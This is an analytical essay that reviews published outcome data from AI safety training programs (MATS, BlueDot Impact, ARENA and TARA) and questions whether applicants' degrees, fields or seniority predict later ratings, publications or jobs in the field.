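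The composite score also failed to predict the results of a take-home test that Anthropic designed. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of 0.05 (interval −0.17 to 0.26) among 87 applicants who had passed several rounds of selection. The coding test's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, which could easily be chance.

Organizers of a Yale fellowship that introduced students to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, had a similar experience. They scored applicants' interviews, then later ranked the fellows by how involved they had become in the campus group, from dropping out to becoming its president. Over four rounds in 2019 and 2020, the correlations between interview scores and later involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organizers concluded that the scores were no help and stopped using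 them to choose fellows.

Range restriction was probably weaker at Yale in some rounds. In spring 2020, the organizers interviewed only 22 people and admitted most of them, and the correlation was still close to zero. But they never ranked more than 17 fellows at a time, and the interval for that round ran from −0.67 to 0.66, so the interviews could have predicted very well or worse than chance. The organizers also couldn't learn much from the people they rejected, since almost none of them joined the group. MATS could learn more from its rejected applicants, because they can still publish papers or get safety jobs, and much of that information is public.

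Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues had far more data in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, which covers 4,659 alumni of programs across the United States and 593 graduates of two of them. Grades, admission test scores and the length of the gap after college didn't predict how people did in the program, where they later worked or how much research they did, even when the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths. Small samples can't explain that result, but range restriction could, because everyone in the study had been admitted. The metrics are more like MATS's coding test than its education question. All the students were pursuing the same two doctorates, so the study can't show whether a PhD helps someone in AI safety.

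### Education level and mentor ratings

The analysts directly tested whether education level predicted mentors' ratings by including it in a regression. The five predictors for cohort 7.0 were education level, the coding score and the three skill counts (familiar, applied and expert). For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, they added human reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation, for a total of nine predictors.

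Nine predictors are a lot for 55 or 67 people. On average, k predictors made up of random numbers produce an R² of k/(n − 1) among n people. The usual correction is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1).

The first four columns in the table come from MATS, and the last two apply these formulas.

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | R² | R² from random numbers | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
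| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In cohort 7.0, the application data predicted ratings no better than random numbers. The result for cohort 8.0 is unlikely to be luck, because nine useless predictors would do that well less than 1% of the time. For cohort 9.0, they would do so about 10% of the time. Even the adjusted figures probably overstate how well these models would predict a new cohort's ratings, because the coefficients were fitted to an earlier cohort.

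MATS plots the coefficients for education and the other predictors, but it doesn't list them in a table or calculate their confidence intervals. In its commentary, MATS doesn't discuss education separately and notes only that no feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. The size and direction of a degree's separate effect are therefore unknown.

The R² values limit how strong the correlation between education level and ratings could have been, because no single predictor can explain more than the whole model. In cohort 7.0, the correlation was at most 0.28 in either direction (the square root of 0.077, the unrounded R²). The limits for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, 0.58 and 0.51, are too high to be much use. These limits apply only to the fellows in the sample and to education as MATS coded it, on a single scale from no college to doctorate.

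In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four reviewers' scores alone had an R² of 0.18 in cohort 9.0. Adding education, the coding test and the skill counts raised it to 0.26, about the increase expected from five random predictors. In cohort 8.0, the reviewers' scores and skill counts together had an R² of 0.20, compared with 0.34 for the full model. Education could explain part of this 0.14 difference, but the two models cover different numbers of fellows (86 and 67), and the corresponding difference in cohort 9.0 was only 0.05.

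Even a clear coefficient for education would be easy to misread. Someone deciding whether to do a PhD wants to know its total effect, including the papers they would write and the independence they would gain. MATS's models include publication record and research independence as separate predictors. If a PhD made people more independent and mentors rated them higher for it, that benefit would appear in the coefficient for independence, and the coefficient for the PhD could show no effect.

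MATS singles out research independence as a feature that "looks meaningful" in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. This fits the CEO's impression that people with research experience do better, but it is weak support because the coefficients are uncertain, the two samples are small, and people can learn to work independently outside a university.

The ratings may also be hard to predict. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the middle half of fellows in each cohort had ratings less than two points apart on a ten-point scale. In cohort 8.0, they scored between 6.56 and 7.75. So small differences in how generously mentors rate could matter as much as real differences between fellows.

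Mentors also tended to score a fellow high on everything or low on everything. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. The analysts see this as a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression affects each score. Another possible explanation is that good fellows are good at most things. If it is a halo effect, a mentor who was impressed by a fellow's credentials might have given them higher marks for research.

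Reviewers' grades for the research plans that fellows wrote during the program correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. The grades also had almost no relationship with whether the fellow published. A background that predicted good ratings might therefore not predict good research plans, and treating either measure alone as "success" could be misleading.

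### Referees as a clue to field

MATS doesn't include applicants' fields in its models, but for cohort 9.0 it recorded where their referees worked. This table comes from MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. Fellows could have up to two referees, so the same fellow may appear in two rows.

| Referee's workplace | Fellows with such a referee | Their average rating | Average for the other fellows | Difference |
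|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia, AI or machine learning | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 | −0.49 |
| AI or machine learning industry | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 | −0.33 |
| AI safety organization | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 | +0.33 |
| Academia, other science or engineering | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 | +0.52 |

If a referee's field indicates the fellow's own, people from academic machine learning did worse than people from other sciences, but the evidence is weak. Judging by the spread of ratings in the cohort, the −0.49 has a margin of error of nearly 0.5, and the +0.52, which rests on nine people, has a margin of almost 0.8. MATS also compared seven types of referee, so one borderline result could easily be due to chance.

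A referee's field is also a poor guide to the applicant's own. A physicist who spent a summer in a machine learning lab might ask its head for a reference, and would then count under machine learning. Fellows with referees in academic machine learning may also have been younger, since students are more likely to ask a professor than a colleague.

Selection may also have contributed. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in cohort 10.0, mentors' teams ranked 11.3% of applicants with a referee in academic AI or machine learning, compared with 7.1% of those without one. If the teams had the same preference in cohort 9.0, fellows without such a referee would have needed other strengths to get in, and those strengths could explain their higher ratings. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization had a larger advantage (19.6% compared with 7.2%), yet fellows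 with one also got somewhat better ratings. MATS found that including whether an applicant had a safety referee didn't improve the model's predictions once it had the reviewers' scores. It didn't report the same test for machine learning referees, although the difference in ratings was larger for them.

### Publications

Publications are a more objective outcome than ratings, and MATS tracks papers by alumni of cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that the tracker lists at least one publication for 215 of 382 alumni (56%). The rate ranges from 14% for cohort 9.0, which had only just finished, to 94% for people who took the cohort 6.0 extension.

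The analysts used the same kinds of application data, including education, to predict who had published. The AUCs look less respectable when compared with the last column, a rough estimate of the AUC that the same number of random predictors would give, assuming five predictors for the first two cohorts and nine for the others.

| Cohort | Alumni in the model | Published | AUC (95% interval) | AUC from random numbers |
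|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.88) | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 (0.54 to 0.94) | 0.78 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 (0.56 to 0.97) | 0.90 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.88) | 0.75 |

Random numbers can do this well because the analysts tested each model on the same people they used to fit it. With nine predictors and only 21 people, some combination of predictors will usually score most of those who published above most of those who didn't. Some software limits how closely a model can fit the data, which would lower the figures in the last column. Even so, these AUCs are no evidence that education or anything else on the application form predicted publication. MATS warns that the results are likely optimistic and would be lower for new people. But it also describes the data as carrying "moderate signal", and it gives the sample sizes as about 50 to 80, when none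 of the four samples is in that range.

The models for cohorts 6.0 to 8.0 also leave out most fellows. They cover only people who didn't stay for an extension, because MATS assigned everyone to the latest stage they took part in. In cohort 8.0, they cover 21 of 96 people. Across cohorts 5.0 to 8.0, 75% of those who took an extension had a publication, compared with 59% of those who didn't. In the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, many fellows commented that the extension was often the only time they produced work they could show to others.

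Leaving these people out could hide an effect of education or create a false one. Fellows needed a mentor's endorsement for the 2024 extension, so if mentors preferred people with doctorates, many of the most productive PhD holders would be missing. But doctoral students often have a university to return to. Those who skipped the extension for that reason could still have published, which would make education look more useful than it was.

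How the analysts handled missing answers is also unclear. According to the write-up, they dropped anyone with incomplete data, but according to MATS's summary page, they filled the gaps with averages. The second account is more likely, since the model for cohort 9.0 includes all 87 alumni in the tracker, but only 55 fellows from that cohort had complete enough records for the model of mentors' ratings. Filling gaps makes a person with a missing answer look average on that question. If the analysts did this for education, it would probably make any real relationship between degrees and publications look weaker.

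According to MATS, the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record contributed most to the models predicting publication in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. It would make sense for people who had published before to publish again, and people often get their first paper through a PhD. But only 23 people in those two models had published anything. The analysts also counted any paper in the tracker and did not describe checking that the work began after the person joined MATS, so some papers could have come from research already under way when the person applied.

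## BlueDot Impact's course alumni

BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course was much easier to get into than MATS, so its participants probably varied more in background. The organizers looked up what participants were doing two years later and had everyone's application, so they could have calculated success rates by degree, field or seniority for several hundred people. They published only the overall result and part of a comparison based on participants' earlier career plans.

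### The 2022 course and its follow-up

The course began in January 2022. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's CEO, ran it with Jamie Bernardi and wrote the follow-up in May 2024. According to BlueDot Impact, 450 people applied and 342 (76%) received offers.

The application form asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. From these answers, the staff estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety when they got in.

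To find out what alumni did afterwards, the staff searched their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for "signs of AI safety-motivated work". They also surveyed the alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 were now working roughly full time on AI safety, 105 more than at the start.

Looking people up avoids much of the uncertainty that missing replies caused in MATS's surveys. But if someone left no trace online and didn't answer the survey, the staff presumably counted them as not working in AI safety. This could undercount some fields more than others, since a researcher usually has a list of papers, while a civil servant working on AI policy might have only a profile with an outdated job title. BlueDot doesn't report the survey's response rate or how many of the 123 it found only through the survey.

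The staff also had more information at the end than at the start. Someone who was already doing unpaid research in 2022 but barely mentioned it on the form could look like a newcomer two years later, when the staff found their blog. Both counts depend on the judgment of people with a stake in the course, and BlueDot doesn't describe any outside check.

### 36%, 37% or something else

BlueDot reports that 37% of the 342 people were working on AI safety, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. A figure of 37% would require at least 125 people in the field, or a total of about 329 to 336. Perhaps BlueDot excluded a few people who turned down their offers or whom it couldn't find.

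Who is counted in the total matters much more than one percentage point. The 342 are people who received offers. BlueDot also calls them participants, alumni and graduates, although it admits that in 2022 it had "no idea if people were doing the readings or who attended each session". So someone who skipped every session and later joined a safety team would count as a success.

Attendance at a later course suggests how much this could matter. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session. At that rate, about 229 of the 342 in 2022 would have stayed that long. If all 123 people who ended up in AI safety were among those 229, the success rate for those who stayed would be 54%. If those who dropped out did just as well, it would still be 36%.

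BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives a third possible total: 400 participants in the organization's first AI safety course, in 2022. This may be a different course, since Erwan describes the January one as the second run and BlueDot didn't exist until that August. If it is the same course, the rate falls to 31%.

The most useful rate for a newcomer excludes the 18 people who were already in the field. If all 18 stayed, 105 of the other 324, or 32%, moved into AI safety. If some of the 18 left, more than 105 newcomers moved in, because 105 is only the difference between the two totals.

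### Did earlier career plans predict success?

BlueDot divides the 105 newcomers into two groups. In their applications, 85 had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting into the field. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or because they hadn't done any career planning.

So 81% of the newcomers who succeeded had wanted to do this work beforehand. BlueDot doesn't say how many of all 324 newcomers had wanted to, so we can't tell how well prior intention predicts success. The published numbers fit any of the following cases.

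| Newcomers with plans (assumed) | Success rate with plans | Success rate without plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 of 100 (85%) | 20 of 224 (9%) |
| 200 | 85 of 200 (43%) | 20 of 124 (16%) |
| 262 | 85 of 262 (32%) | 20 of 62 (32%) |
| 300 | 85 of 300 (28%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |

Newcomers with plans were more likely to succeed than those without only if fewer than about 262 of the 324 had plans. The number could have been that high, because the course mostly attracted people who already cared about the subject. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, quotes Bernardi that people take a course "because they're already interested in the topic". In its founding announcement, BlueDot Impact likewise described its audience as interested, skilled people who wanted support to change careers.

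Still, people can be interested in a topic without planning a career in it, and one of the course's aims was to motivate people to work in the field. Those who already planned a career in AI safety were probably more likely to get a job in it, but the advantage could be slight or enormous. BlueDot's staff could measure it from the 342 people's applications they already read to identify the 18.

Even with those numbers, the comparison would need care. Applicants knew the organizers would read their plans, so some may have exaggerated their interest in AI safety. The group without plans also mixes people who were committed to another career with people who hadn't thought about it yet. Those who hadn't thought about it are probably younger on average, so an apparent effect of intention could partly be an effect of seniority.

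BlueDot also used people's earlier plans to estimate the course's effect. It believes that most of the 20 who had expressed no interest would not be working in AI safety without the course, though in its conclusion it says this of all 20. It credits the course with helping the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them. By this estimate, most of the successes were people who already had plans, but the course made the biggest difference to people who didn't. That difference is partly a result of the method, since BlueDot was unlikely to count anyone who already had plans as someone who would have stayed out of the field.

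A comparison with rejected applicants would be more informative. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programs, including BlueDot, and found that none had published such a comparison. The 108 applicants who didn't receive offers for BlueDot's 2022 course had filled in the same form as those who did. If the rejected applicants with plans entered the field about as often as accepted applicants with similar plans, that would suggest the plans mattered more than the course. The two groups would still differ in whatever led the organizers to accept one and reject the other.

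A similar study of more recent courses might not be able to test intention, because BlueDot now selects for it. In its April 2026 advice to applicants, BlueDot says it wants people who are "already taking action", for example by applying for jobs, building things or talking to people in the field. It suggests they ask themselves, "Will I act on this fully within six months?" It rejects more than half of applicants to its *AGI Strategy* course and about 75% of applicants to *Frontier AI Governance*. If nearly everyone admitted has a plan, there are few people without one to compare them with. This selection could also raise success rates even if the teaching stayed the same.

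### Degree, field and seniority in the 2022 data

BlueDot's follow-up doesn't report outcomes by degree, field or seniority, or even how many of the 342 had a particular background. It also doesn't list what jobs the 123 people had, so it doesn't distinguish a university researcher from an operations manager at a charity.

This is a pity, because BlueDot's data suit the question better than MATS's in some ways. BlueDot had both CVs and traced outcomes for the same people, and it had accepted most of its applicants, so range restriction should be much milder than at MATS. The group was also fairly large. Suppose a third of the 324 newcomers had a graduate degree. A gap of 11 percentage points or more between their success rate and the other newcomers' would then be unlikely to arise by chance.

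This analysis would need to allow for people who were still studying. A first-year undergraduate in January 2022 would probably still have been at university in early 2024, and so would seem less successful than a software engineer who had changed jobs. But a PhD student could count as working full time on AI safety by choosing a suitable thesis topic.

BlueDot could test sooner whether background matters by looking at the quality of people's course projects. Jones reports that 50% of participants in the June 2024 course submitted a project and that judges rated 56% of those as high quality, or 28% of all participants. Jones doesn't break down these results by background, but BlueDot could compare the judges' scores with people's applications within months of a course. However, a project limited to about 20 hours is weak evidence of how someone's later career will go.

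BlueDot tried to develop participants' critical thinking, clear writing and "research taste", the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Jones writes that participants often struggle with these skills, and that many hiring managers find them missing in people trying to enter AI safety. The staff considered admitting only people who were already strong in all three, but few applicants would have qualified. A research degree might teach these skills, but Jones doesn't say whether participants with one were better at them.

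### The claim that 25% land "impactful roles"

BlueDot Impact claims on its home page that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course, but it gives no definition, sample, date or method. Thomas-Walters made the same criticism when BlueDot had raised $35 million. BlueDot has since raised $71 million and still hasn't explained the claim.

BlueDot's earlier figures don't settle what the claim means, because they differ in almost every respect.

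| Date of claim | Outcome | People included | Time allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Working roughly full time on AI safety | 342 people offered places in 2022 | About two years | 36% |
| 2025 | "High-impact jobs" | About 5,000 people trained since 2022 | Varies | About 20% |
| 2026 | "Impactful roles" | "Graduates" | Six months after a course | 25% |

Within weeks, BlueDot Impact described the first result differently. In a June 2024 fundraising appeal, it wrote that the 123 people were working in "impactful AI safety roles". The original count was of people working on AI safety, and the staff hadn't said they assessed the impact of each job.

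BlueDot Impact gave the second figure in a 2025 post, writing that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 trainees had high-impact jobs. The trainees had taken courses in AI policy and biosecurity as well as technical AI safety. BlueDot gives no method for this figure either. Many of the 5,000 had only recently taken a course, which could explain why the share is lower than in the 2022 follow-up.

A 25% success rate within six months is harder to explain when only about 20% had succeeded over a longer period. Recent graduates may be doing better, since BlueDot has become more selective and the field has more jobs. The new figure may also cover only people who finished a course, or count a wider range of roles, such as internships or short grants, which would make 25% much easier to reach.

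The figure is also hard to apply to all of BlueDot's alumni. A quarter of 10,000 alumni is 2,500 people, but BlueDot Impact's blog quotes an estimate that only two to three thousand people worldwide work full time on making AI go well. Unless nearly all of them took a BlueDot course, either "impactful roles" must include a lot of other work, such as biosecurity, or the 25% must come from a smaller group of graduates.

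The group is probably smaller, because many alumni are too recent for six months to have passed. Longterm Wiki's saved copy of BlueDot's home page from March 2026 lists over 6,000 alumni, and by that autumn the number was over 10,000. If both numbers were up to date, about two-fifths of the autumn total had joined since March.

The six-month limit would also affect any comparison between backgrounds. Jones wrote in 2024 that BlueDot's impact was slow to show because people often had to learn more before they could contribute much. An experienced engineer may change jobs within six months, while a student has to finish a degree first. More experienced people would therefore look more successful after six months, even if the students caught up two years later.

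### What BlueDot reports about participants' careers

BlueDot Impact's impact report for 2023 describes in broad terms who took its courses but not which of them succeeded. According to BlueDot, over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, including people at major AI companies, top universities and governments. It had also run a pilot course on pandemics for 100 professionals in medicine, public health and synthetic biology. The only evidence of what individuals gained is a handful of anonymous testimonials, none of which mentions a new job.

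According to the report, the courses are part time because BlueDot expects the most ambitious and skilled people to have demanding jobs already. In its 2024 appeal, BlueDot listed policymakers, start-up CEOs, journalists, and technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic among the people it had trained. This makes it harder to interpret the later claim that around 1,000 graduates "now work in high-impact jobs", since a government adviser who took a course and returned to the same job could be one of them. If BlueDot counted such people, senior participants would have a high success rate without anyone changing jobs. In the 2022 follow-up, the staff at least identified the 18 people who were already in the field.

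In 2025 BlueDot planned an *AGI Strategy* course for leaders and entrepreneurs, an *AI Governance* course for policymakers, and a *Technical AI Safety* course for machine learning engineers. It also listed economists, philosophers, treaty negotiators and cybersecurity specialists among the people the field needed. These plans suggest that BlueDot sees a use for many kinds of expertise, but they aren't evidence of course outcomes. The same is true of its admissions decisions. In 2026 it said it had turned down "plenty of people from prestigious institutions" who wrote three-word applications and accepted people with more modest job titles.

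The 2026 posts listed on BlueDot's blog don't include an impact report or any other alumni follow-up. The closest in subject is a post about hiring at more than ten AI safety organizations. According to its title (BlueDot Impact, 2026), they most need "people who can hit the ground running". That would favor applicants with relevant experience, but it doesn't show how much experience is enough or whether a degree can replace it.

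BlueDot Impact made a stronger claim about seniority in a post about its plan to help launch new companies. It was looking for "serial entrepreneurs rather than junior talent" because, it said, past success is the best predictor of future success. It had already attracted 15 founders to *AGI Strategy* who had each raised at least $1 million, and had invited a handful of them to work on their ideas in person. But the post doesn't compare serial entrepreneurs with less experienced founders, and BlueDot was still testing whether it could recruit serial entrepreneurs to work on biological threats.

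## ARENA, TARA and AI Safety Camp

ARENA surveys its participants on the last day of a five-week course, whereas BlueDot waited two years before looking up what its 2022 alumni were doing. Nearly all ARENA participants answer, so missing replies are less of a problem than in MATS's surveys, but few people can find a new job in five weeks. TARA has followed up some of its graduates a year later, and AI Safety Camp had outsiders look up its alumni. None of the three has published success rates by degree, field or seniority.

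### Five ARENA cohorts

ARENA has reported on its last five cohorts, 143 people in total, in roughly the same format. Participants rated their own skills and described their job prospects.

| | 4.0 (Sept–Oct 2024) | 5.0 (Apr–May 2025) | 6.0 (Sept–Oct 2025) | 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026) | 8.0 (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Held or were pursuing a doctorate | 4 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
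| Over a year as a professional software engineer | 10 (over four years) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Already working on AI safety | Not given | 8 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Interpretability skill out of 10, start and end | 5.6 out of 7, end only | 3.4, 6.1 | 3.7, 6.1 | 3.7, 7.0 | 3.7, 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning skill, start and end | 5.4 out of 7, end only | 3.2, 6.4 | 3.2, 5.8 | 4.0, 7.0 | 3.0, 6.0 |
| Evaluations skill, start and end | 6.0 out of 7, end only | 3.9, 7.5 | 4.2, 7.0 | 4.5, 7.9 | 3.7, 7.3 |
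| Confirmed full-time AI safety job, starting within four months | 4 | 8 | 4 | None reported | 6 |
| In a hiring process for an AI safety job | Not given | Not given | At least 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Applying or planning to apply | 24 | 19 | 23 | 24 or 25 | 13 |

Some rows mix definitions. For cohort 4.0, ARENA writes in one place that four people had a PhD and in another that four either had one or were studying for one, so the number comparable with later cohorts could be higher than four. For cohort 8.0, the people "already working on AI safety" include some who had recently finished another program or fellowship.

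According to ARENA, all six people with confirmed jobs in cohort 8.0 and most of the eight in cohort 5.0 had their offers before they arrived, so the course did not lead to those offers. They account for at least 11 of the 22 jobs in the table. ARENA's staff described the four jobs from cohort 4.0 as "immediate transitions to AI safety roles", and a reader asked how four people had completed entire hiring processes in about a month. The later cohorts suggest that some of the four may already have had offers.

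Two people in ARENA's cohort 8.0 entered hiring processes because they were at the course, which is ARENA's clearest evidence of its effect on hiring. The staff call these "counterfactual placements", but neither had a job yet.

Cohorts with more doctorates tended to have more confirmed jobs. Across the five cohorts, the rank correlation between the share of doctorates and the share of confirmed jobs is 0.8, counting cohort 7.0 as having none. This is weak evidence that a PhD helps. With only five cohorts, a correlation that strong in either direction would turn up by chance about 13% of the time. The two cohorts with the most jobs also had the most people who were already working on AI safety, which would explain the jobs at least as well. ARENA also doesn't say who had the jobs, so it may not have been the people with doctorates.

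As in MATS's follow-up, doctoral students could more easily count as employed. ARENA counted people who would "continue pursuing" full-time safety work, and the eight in cohort 5.0 were mainly research scientists or doctoral students.

None of the five reports tracks participants after the last day, though they mention a few alumni in passing. One participant in cohort 5.0, a doctoral researcher at University College London, also gave that cohort a guest talk on reinforcement learning. She returned as a guest speaker for the next cohort, by then at Google DeepMind. ARENA hopes for this kind of outcome, but someone already qualified to lecture the class might have reached Google DeepMind without taking the course.

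### Gains in skill

Skill gains, which are available for every cohort since 5.0, don't follow the share of doctorates. Averaged over the three subjects, participants' ratings rose by 3.2 points in cohort 5.0, 2.6 in 6.0, 3.2 in 7.0 and 3.1 in 8.0. Cohort 6.0 had the smallest gain and 7.0 the largest, although their shares of doctorates were almost the same (26% and 24%).

Cohort 6.0 also had four undergraduates, compared with one in 7.0, but four people are too few to explain a gap that size, even if they learned less than the others. If the other 23 had gained as much as the average person in cohort 7.0, the four undergraduates would have had to finish about a point less skilled than they started.

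Participants' self-ratings are not very reliable. Some people in cohort 6.0 told ARENA that the ratings missed some of their progress, because they hadn't known at the start how much there was to learn. ARENA later began asking participants whether their original ratings had been accurate. In cohort 7.0, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated, underestimated and correctly judged their skills. In cohort 8.0, most thought their ratings had been about right, but a significant minority thought they had been too low and two thought they had been too high.

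ARENA also appears to have made a copying error. Its summary for cohort 6.0 gives starting averages of 3.7 for interpretability and 4.2 for evaluations, but the section on selection gives 3.4 and 3.9, which are the figures for cohort 5.0. Using the lower figures would raise cohort 6.0's average gain from 2.6 to 2.8 points, so nearly a third of its shortfall against cohort 7.0 depends on which figures are right.

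These problems would matter more when comparing entrants from different backgrounds. A neuroscientist with a doctorate may be more aware of what she doesn't know about machine learning than a confident undergraduate. If she first rates herself 2 and he rates himself 5, and both finish at 7, she appears to have gained more than twice as much. She may have learned more, or may just have rated herself more modestly at the start.

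### When a background counts as a success

ARENA has four criteria for a successful course: finding high-quality participants, teaching them useful skills, bringing them into the AI safety community and speeding up their careers. By the first criterion, an impressive background counts as a success before anyone has observed an outcome.

Suppose ARENA admits a particle physicist with a PhD and a self-taught programmer with no degree. After the course, the physicist goes back to physics and the programmer joins a safety team. The physicist still improves ARENA's result on the first criterion, because the staff count doctorates as evidence of quality. Concluding from a good overall assessment that physicists with doctorates do well at ARENA would therefore be circular, because their doctorates count towards that assessment.

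Five cohorts with quite different backgrounds have met this criterion. In cohort 4.0, the main evidence of quality was ten software engineers with over four years' experience. In 5.0, it was 11 people with or pursuing doctorates. Cohort 6.0 included more undergraduates, and the staff felt "vindicated" in having accepted them. In 7.0, they praised both the higher academic seniority and the software engineers who wanted to change careers, and in 8.0 they praised the number of academics. All of these people may well have been excellent, but if more engineers, more academics and more undergraduates all count as signs of a strong cohort, the criterion can't be used to judge which of them are better suited to the course.

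ARENA interprets the starting skill ratings just as flexibly. When cohort 7.0 rated itself higher than earlier cohorts, ARENA wrote that this fitted the impression of a "particularly high-powered" group. When cohort 8.0 rated itself lower, the staff didn't take this as a sign of weakness, partly because the cohort was the most academically senior so far. They thought doctoral researchers from other fields were probably more aware of what they had yet to learn.

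That is a reasonable explanation, and it may be right. But it means that participants' backgrounds determine how ARENA reads their ratings, so the ratings can't then confirm that the backgrounds were good ones. (ARENA also describes the cohort's ratings as lower in all three subjects, when its average for interpretability was 3.7 both times.)

The staff come closest to comparing people by seniority in their remarks about undergraduates. Undergraduates did exceptionally well in selection for cohort 6.0 compared with earlier rounds, and those who got in showed strong technical skills. The staff concluded that applicants needn't see a lack of academic seniority as a barrier. The youngest participant, aged 18, and the oldest, aged 53, both enjoyed the course and felt they had met their goals. This is decent evidence that an undergraduate can keep up with ARENA's material, but it doesn't show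 how likely undergraduates are to get a job in AI safety. The four undergraduates were also chosen over many other applicants.

Selection also makes it hard to separate the effect of a doctorate from the effect of interest in AI safety. ARENA chose more experienced people for cohort 5.0, but its staff write that they didn't set out to admit more people with doctorates. They favored applicants who could show substantial engagement with AI safety, and thought this might have caused the increase. If so, some of those with doctorates got in because of their work on safety, and we can learn little from them about how an ordinary PhD holder would fare.

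### What ARENA could compare

ARENA could report its outcomes by background without collecting new data. It knows participants' highest degrees, presumably learns about their work experience from applications and interviews, and asks about jobs in its final survey. The first criterion would be much more useful if the staff reported results on the fourth criterion separately for each group they describe under the first.

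A single cohort would be too small to show whether outcomes differ by background. In cohort 8.0, 12 of the 26 people had or were pursuing a doctorate. If five of the six confirmed jobs had gone to them, the rates would be 42% for that group and 7% for the other 14, but a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance 6% or 7% of the time. Splitting the cohort by field would leave groups too small to compare, since the academics alone came from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, among other subjects.

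Combining all five cohorts would help a lot. According to the table, they included 41 people who had or were pursuing a doctorate and 102 who weren't. If about half of all participants had found work in AI safety a year later, a gap of 18 percentage points between the two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. The 32 experienced software engineers would allow a similar comparison, although cohort 4.0 defined "experienced" as over four years and the others required only one. ARENA would need to exclude people who already worked in AI safety, or at least report them separately. Otherwise, differences between people with doctorates and those with other backgrounds could mostly reflect how many in each group had already changed careers.

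### Who took TARA

ARENA's course lasts five weeks, and some people can't easily leave work for that long. ARENA pays for travel and accommodation but offers no stipend, and several participants in cohort 4.0 said they had too little notice to arrange leave easily. Of the 133 people selected for cohorts 5.0 to 8.0, 26 (about a fifth) didn't attend the cohort they were selected for. Their reasons included visas and personal circumstances, and three deferred to a later cohort. ARENA doesn't say how many couldn't leave a job.

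TARA's organizers designed their Saturday course for people in this position. When advertising the 2026 program, TARA said that 45% of its first cohort, or about nine people, were full-time professionals.

TARA reaches people with jobs, but they may have been a minority of its first cohort, and we don't know whether a full-time program would also have reached them. ARENA also attracts many software engineers, some of whom leave their jobs to attend. To show that it reaches different people, TARA could ask participants whether they had considered a full-time course and what stopped them. It instead asked how likely they were to finish ARENA's curriculum alone. Nine of the 19 who completed the program put their chances at 30% or lower, which suggests that the structure helped, but a student free to take a full-time course over the summer could have given the same answer.

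TARA may also reach people whom distance would otherwise exclude. Its organizers wanted to serve people who couldn't leave their families for months. But distance alone doesn't keep people out of ARENA, whose cohort 5.0 included participants from Australia, the Philippines, India and Singapore.

### Completion and career plans at TARA

Nineteen of the 21 participants finished, a high rate for a course that takes up 14 Saturdays. Each paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. They also studied an average of about three and a half hours a week outside the sessions, not counting the project weeks. The completion rate suggests people can fit the course around other commitments, but TARA doesn't report whether the two who dropped out had full-time jobs. If both did, about seven of the nine professionals finished, while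 all of the students and others did.

The organizers paired participants with someone different each week, hoping that people with more and less experience would learn from each other. Some participants felt that the mismatch in skill held them back. This hints that prior experience affected what people thought of the course, but the organizers don't say which partner was more frustrated, or whether the more experienced participants were the ones with jobs.

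After the course, 15 of the 19 were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, six of them much more. One student was less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was difficult. The two people who dropped out didn't take the final survey. Counting both as no more motivated would lower the share from 79% to 71%.

A later advertisement in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* (Broeren, 2026) gives a higher figure, saying that 91% were "more likely to pursue a career in AI safety". No whole number of people out of 19 gives 91%, so it must come from a different group, perhaps one that includes participants in 2026.

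Motivation is easier to change than employment, and someone with a good salary or a mortgage may stay in her job even after becoming much more motivated. TARA could usefully have reported whether the professionals were as likely as the students to become more motivated, and whether they then acted on it.

By the time TARA's organizers published their findings, one participant had an offer from a research program and three had gained part-time AI safety roles through their projects. Part-time roles suit people who want to keep their jobs while they try out the field. ARENA's count of confirmed jobs includes only full-time positions, so it would leave out a graduate who spent two days a week on safety research, even though TARA would consider that a success.

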